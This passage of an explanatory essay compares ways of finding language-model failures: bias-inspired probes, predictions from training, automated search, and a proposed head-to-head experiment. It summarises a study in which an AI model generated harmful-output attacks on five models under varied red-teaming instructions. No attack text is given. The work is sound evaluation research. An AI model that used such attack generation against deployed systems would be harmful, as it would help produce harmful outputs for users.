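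This approach needs no theory of why models fail, but a perfect score does not rule out errors. A model that gets 200 out of 200 right could still have a true error rate of about 1.5%, since a model with that rate would get a perfect score about 5% of the time. Unlike a bias-inspired probe, a list of wrong answers also gives no explanation, so someone has to study the errors and guess what they have in common.

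### Starting from how models are trained

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues drew their hypotheses from a different source, the way language models are trained. A model learns to predict text, so they expected it to do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability ought not to matter. Decoding a simple cipher is one such task, because the rules determine the answer. GPT-4 decoded the message correctly 51% of the time when it was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable one.

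With this approach, as with bias-inspired testing, the tester predicts the failure beforehand, which is the main strength of bias-inspired testing. Its predictions are sometimes better. For example, it accounts for Codex's preference for the usual order of operations without any comparison with people.

In 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated some of their tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models, especially on uncommon versions of familiar tasks, but its performance was still better when the answer or the task was more probable. Such tests may become less informative as developers add more training beyond text prediction, because text prediction then explains less of what a model does.

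A model's training gives no clear reason to expect some of the biases that human psychology predicts, such as favoring inaction or rating people poorly for making the same statistical judgment the model makes. Human experiments are a useful source of ideas for tests of these biases, even if the training text later turns out to explain them.

### Testers tend to find what they look for

The choice of biases determines which errors a test can find. Organisers of general red-teaming also have to tell testers what to do, although the method looks more open. Feffer, Qian and colleagues studied how much those instructions matter in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026). They reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods and found that instructions ranged from one sentence to several hundred words, and from an open invitation to look for bad behaviour to a detailed list of risks.

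They then tested the effect of instructions using AI models instead of human testers. They produced 45 versions of five real sets of instructions, each naming different risks at different levels of detail. One model used these versions to generate attacks on five models, including itself. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results. The study measured harmful outputs, not reliability errors, but any test that depends on instructions could have the same problem.

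The average success rate was about 17%. Instructions with examples of the target behaviour succeeded 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% for those without. Medium-length instructions succeeded 14.9% of the time, compared with 18.0% for short ones and 19.2% for long ones. The main results were similar when a more advanced model generated the attacks.

Feffer and colleagues also estimated how much the results depended on the risk named in the instructions. A typical difference between risks multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical difference between target models multiplied them by 1.31. Starting from a success rate of 17.2%, these would raise it to about 20.5% and 21.4%, so the risk mattered nearly as much as the model. These estimates are rough because they cover only three types of risk and five models. The effects of examples are also uncertain, because each of the five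 original sets either had examples or did not, and the sets differed in other ways.

The comparison with the framing effect in the study's title only partly fits. In the disease problem, both descriptions refer to the same facts, whereas asking for a different type of harm changes the task, so different results are to be expected. The changes in length are closer to framing because they don't change what is being searched for.

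Finding few failures of one kind is evidence about a model only if the testers looked for that kind. A model that passes 30 tests based on human biases may still fail in ways that no psychologist had reason to study.

### When bias-inspired probes are worth using

The probes are cheap. Malberg and colleagues spent $793.55 to test 20 models on 30,000 pairs of prompts, or about 0.13 cents per comparison. Pan and colleagues put the cost of their adaptive test at $8 to $12 per 100 exam questions, or roughly 10 cents each. The two projects used different models at different prices, and neither figure includes the researchers' time, but a simple pair of prompts will usually cost much less than a conversation between several models.

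Anyone who can send prompts to a model can use bias-inspired tests, including customers and regulators with no access to its internal workings. This is an advantage over methods that need the model's activations, but most alternatives also need only prompts.

The more distinctive advantage of these tests is that they start with a prediction. Imagine a model that makes a random mistake on 1% of prompts. A search through 1,000 prompts would find about ten failures, and nearly all would disappear on a second run. A tester who predicts that estimates will rise after a high number and fall after a low one is much less likely to mistake chance for a pattern. Testers can also predict the form of the error, as Jones and Steinhardt did when they expected Codex to simplify the condition for deleting files.

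A result that confirms such a prediction often suggests a remedy. If seeing an earlier grade lowers a new one, the developer can remove the earlier grade from the prompt. If an automated search returns 47 failing prompts, the developer still has to work out what they have in common. The explanation behind a confirmed prediction can be wrong, so a probe needs a neutral change of wording as a control.

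The largest weakness is that many failures have no human counterpart. For example, language models process fragments of words instead of individual letters, which can make spelling questions hard for reasons that no experiment on people would suggest. Jones and Steinhardt accepted this limit from the start, since they treated people as only one of several systems that might resemble a model.

The probes also become less useful if developers train models on published bias tests. Pan and colleagues suspect that something like this has already weakened the lure on exam questions. A search that generates new prompts each time is harder to prepare for, although developers could still train a model against a fixed set of strategies.

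A sensible tester would use probes early to check a few specific worries about an application, and keep part of the budget for methods that don't depend on those worries. The methods also work well together. In the medical study, the attacking model could add a cognitive lure to another alteration. The tested model answered one question correctly through four rounds of changes, then got it wrong when a lure was combined with a negated answer.

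### How to run a fair comparison

None of the comparisons above tests bias-inspired probes and their main alternatives on the same model with the same budget, using questions that have checkable answers. Medical calculations and short programs would suit such an experiment, because errors in them can be serious and a third party can verify the right answer. The experiment should use one fixed version of a model and, if possible, be repeated on a second.

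A comparison could include bias-inspired probes, automated search, model-written tests, auditing agents, predictions from training, and a baseline that makes random neutral edits to ordinary prompts. Five separate teams would use each method, because one team's results could reflect its skill rather than the method. Each team would get the same model-usage budget and the same number of working hours. Control prompts would count towards the budget, since a probe that needs a control and a neutral version uses three queries per result.

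The organisers should give every team the same written description of what counts as a failure and publish it with the results. Otherwise, differences in instructions could look like differences between methods.

Each team would submit examples of failures along with descriptions, such as "The model overlooks the patient's kidney function when the note lists more than six drugs." The organisers would then write 100 new prompts that fit the description and 100 matched prompts that do not. If the error rates were 30% and 10%, the difference would be more than three and a half standard errors, which is strong evidence that the failure is real. This step would remove one-off mistakes and test whether the team had understood the cause.

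Experts would sort the confirmed failures by type and rate their severity and realism, without knowing which method had produced each one. The organisers would choose the main measure in advance and report the results for every measure separately.

The overlap between methods may be more informative than the totals. Suppose the probes find 12 kinds of failure and the search finds 20, with 4 in common, for 28 in all. If the methods were independent, a standard estimate of the total number of kinds would be 12 × 20 ÷ 4 = 60, leaving 32 that neither found. The true number would probably be higher, because both methods are likely to find the easy failures first.

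In this example, the probes find fewer kinds of failure than the search, but eight of them are kinds the search missed. A team that could afford only one method should choose the search, unless the probes' failures were more serious. A team that already had a search would need to compare those eight with what it could find by spending the probes' budget on more searching. The experiment could also test this if a few of the search teams received twice the budget.
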